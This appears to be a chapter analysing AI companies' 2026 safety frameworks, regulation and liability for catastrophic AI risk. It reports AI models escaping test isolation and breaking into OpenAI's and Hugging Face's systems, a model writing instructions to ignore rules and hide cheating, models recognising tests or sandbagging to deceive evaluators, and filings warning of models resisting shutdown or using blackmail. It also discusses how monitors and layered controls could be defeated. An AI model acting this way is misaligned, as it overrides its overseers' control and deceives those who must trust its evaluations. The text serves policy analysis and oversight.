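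At OpenAI, automated tests come first, and experts investigate further if the results are unclear. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks it needs deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. As in the Manhattan Project, the people who want to go ahead also judge the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

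OpenAI's self-improvement threshold bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do research better than any human scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The second sign would come late. If OpenAI needed four months to confirm it, the company would by then have made as much progress as twenty months would bring at the 2024 pace.

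The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI never gives a probability of extinction that it would accept. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers harm starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. In it, OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels", taking account of both scale and probability, but doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. Outsiders therefore can't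 tell whether OpenAI's limit is closer to Aaronson's 2% or to Compton's three in a million.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies heavily on regular Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers its safeguards adequate. Outside reviewers see some of the reports with few redactions. A separate roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic hopes to reach. The policy no longer includes the earlier pledge to pause.

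The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal council must accept the safety case before the model is released. The company also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

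| Company | Acceptable probability of extinction | Who decides | Whether the rules can stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None stated | Management, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | None stated | Its own leaders, with outside review of some reports | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
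| Google DeepMind | None stated | Internal councils | The main checkpoints come before release and some internal uses |

A framework that puts no number on risk isn't necessarily seriously flawed, since a company could use a doubtful argument to produce a tiny probability. But if the framework also has no outside judge, the company alone decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Models that recognise a test

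Häggström has a more basic objection to all three frameworks. Tests cannot vouch for a machine that is able to deceive its testers.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and a safe model passes the tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 9.6%, so the testers have learned almost nothing.

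Anthropic acknowledged in a draft prospectus for investors that models' awareness of its evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

OpenAI's framework has a rule for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in tests than it could. Testers must find a method that overcomes it, or assume that the model's real ability is at the high end of what is plausible. The rule is sensible for abilities, because a company can assume the worst and add safeguards. It works less well for goals, because builders who assumed the worst about a superintelligence's goals would not build it.

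Another answer is to argue that the model could do no harm even if it tried to deceive people. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) introduces a report by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, and researchers from METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI institute. "Scheming" means that a system hides its abilities and objectives while it pursues the wrong goals. Developers might show that a model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious damage by scheming, or that their controls would stop it. The first two arguments may hold for today's models, but a machine that surpasses people at planning and persuasion could presumably scheme and do serious damage. Builders of superintelligence would have to rely on the controls, or on evidence that the machine isn't inclined to scheme, and that evidence is hard to get from tests that the machine can recognise as tests.

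Developers also hope to catch deception by reading a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind plans to use automated monitors for this, but acknowledges that they may not be enough once models can reason in ways people can't follow. To keep the reasoning honest, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 state that the automated graders that reward a model during training should not see it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the graders saw and punished a plan to cheat, the model might learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. The guidelines also tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which work must stop.

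These are good precautions, but they work only as long as the model shows some sign of danger. The highest level for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. A company could not confirm through monitoring that a model was at that level, and would have to infer it from the model's other abilities. OpenAI says most of its levels for loss of control are still exploratory.

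### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests of several models' hacking ability became dangerous in July 2026. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems, as well as those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

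The models were also operating under reduced safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* partly calls for this, because testers can't measure a dangerous ability, such as hacking, if the model refuses to use it. With safeguards reduced, testers depend on isolation to protect everyone else. The framework's most detailed checks apply when OpenAI is deciding whether to release a model, but in this case the harm occurred before there was a release to approve.

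At least three precautions failed. The isolation did not contain the models. Training had not given them goals that would keep them to their assigned tasks, and they communicated through channels they had no permission to use. People also did not respond adequately to warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

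OpenAI concluded that its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It also found that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they wrote a 91-page report. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not cover the earlier weeks, when the behaviour developed and OpenAI might still have prevented the break-in.

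OpenAI's framework had also given this kind of danger a low priority. In April 2025 the company classed "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, as a subject for research rather than one of its three main categories. It said it did not yet understand the threat well enough. This was a reasonable description of what was known, but a poor reason for weaker checks, because people have the most to fear from dangers they don't understand.

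Outsiders often learned about such behaviour late. In September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned conduct, the earliest from October 2025, and promised to publish more regularly. In one, an unreleased model produced instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and to conceal cheating. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says the company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them. To judge the risk, people would need to know how often models misbehave, which OpenAI cautions the six reports don't show because they describe individual cases.

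### Pauses and a model held back

OpenAI slowed down after the break-in. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also had reason for caution because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level. The *Preparedness Framework* called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*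 shows that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August.

OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests paused in August but continued others because they met new security standards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This kept the promise only if those standards were the safeguards that the framework required, and OpenAI alone judged whether they were.

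OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors nearly all their activity. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the company's security team about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The replay probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because their designers knew what had happened and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid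 a new monitor.

The monitors had a fairer test on 20 September, when a model got onto the internet through a faulty network setting. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese site IT之家, reports that the pause that followed lasted 11 days and that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it.

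This improves on Good's off switch because it comes with the information that Wiener thought an operator needs. It may still be too slow for a superintelligence. The rules allow an hour for an alert and a decision, which would give Vinge's prisoner, thinking at a thousand times human speed, the equivalent of 42 days to act.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. No law forced OpenAI to hold the model back, and a company in a close race presumably loses money by keeping a finished model off the market. But the model still exists, and July's break-in came from a model that OpenAI had never released.

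The November account describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If four independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1% chance that a machine is clever enough to defeat every layer, the total risk is just over 1%, and a fifth layer that the same machine could defeat would hardly change it.

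### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move between stages of development.

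Safety cases come closest to the duty of precaution of anything the companies have proposed, because they put the burden of proof on the builders. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out that aviation and nuclear power already use them, and recommends them for both company self-regulation and government regulation.

The operator of a nuclear plant submits its case to a regulator that can refuse permission, whereas OpenAI submits its case to itself. The November account says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review the company's decisions.

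*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that a model is safe in isolation therefore gives little reason to think it is safe once employees connect it to the company's systems. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment.

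A company that writes a safety case before a training run has to predict abilities that the run will create, whereas an engineer who writes one for a reactor knows what the finished reactor will be. OpenAI admits that new abilities at each level make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A company could divide the run into short stages and write a new case for each, so that it had less to predict each time. This would work only if the model's abilities grew gradually enough for the next review to catch them.

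### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The companies must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

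A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with European rules. It lists loss of control among the risks they must examine, and has them set their own limits in advance on the risks they will accept. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy this code.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

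New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. That clause was close to a legal duty of precaution, at least for release. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with changes that removed the clause and brought the bill closer to California's law.

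The federal government has so far relied on promises from developers. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could fill an important gap in the frameworks, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

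The California and New York laws may still do some good, since a company that publishes a promise can be penalized for breaking it. But neither law requires anyone to get permission before training a superintelligence, and a company could comply with both by publishing a weak framework and following it.

### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose what could hurt their investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's October 2026 filing names "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the filing, models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running, and a model that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

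Anthropic's filing devotes 93 pages, more than a quarter of its length, to risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warns that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could hurt its business.

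Lawyers list even unlikely dangers in such filings to protect the company from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. The filing gives no probability. But Anthropic has warned its shareholders about existential risk, so it can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen it.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the filing plays down the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He also finds that Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders who wanted more caution could not outvote them.

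The filing also shows what a long pause might cost. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, puts Anthropic's cloud-computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, whether or not the company trains anything new. Some of the computing serves customers, who could keep using existing models during a pause. Still, a company that wants to be free to stop would be wise to avoid contracts that make stopping so expensive.

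### Why liability comes too late

The law usually gets people to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. A factory owner who expects to pay for poisoned water has a reason to buy a filter. But extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages, so the threat of damages can't deter developers from risking it.

The threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter even catastrophes smaller than extinction, because a company can't lose more than it has. Investors might value Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times. If it caused $10 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a fifth, so it has a financial reason to prevent only a fifth of the expected harm. Its shareholders would lose no more money in a disaster that killed everyone than in one that bankrupted the company.

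Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, since extinction would leave no one to collect damages.

American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion. If one in a million such accidents would have ended in extinction, the extra damages for each should be $80 billion. If it were one in 40,000, they would be $2 trillion, which might be as much as Anthropic is worth. A court would have to estimate how likely an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face was to lead to something far worse, and experts disagree about such probabilities by a factor of more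 than a hundred. Near-miss damages would probably make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but companies would get no warning from them if the first serious failure caused extinction.

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. An insurer that had to cover the damage would want to inspect the company first and could charge reckless builders more. But it would consider only the losses it might have to pay for, and extinction could cost it no more than any other disaster that bankrupted it. Its premiums would therefore reflect the danger of a large cyberattack much better than the danger of superintelligence.

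A licence works differently, because a regulator can refuse it before anyone takes the risk. Hibbard proposed licences for powerful learning machines in 2003, and a modern version could require builders to convince an independent regulator with a safety case before each large training run. The regulator would need staff who understood the models as well as the companies do, but the companies can pay such people far more. It would have to license training and internal tests as well as release, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and had left the laboratory without permission.
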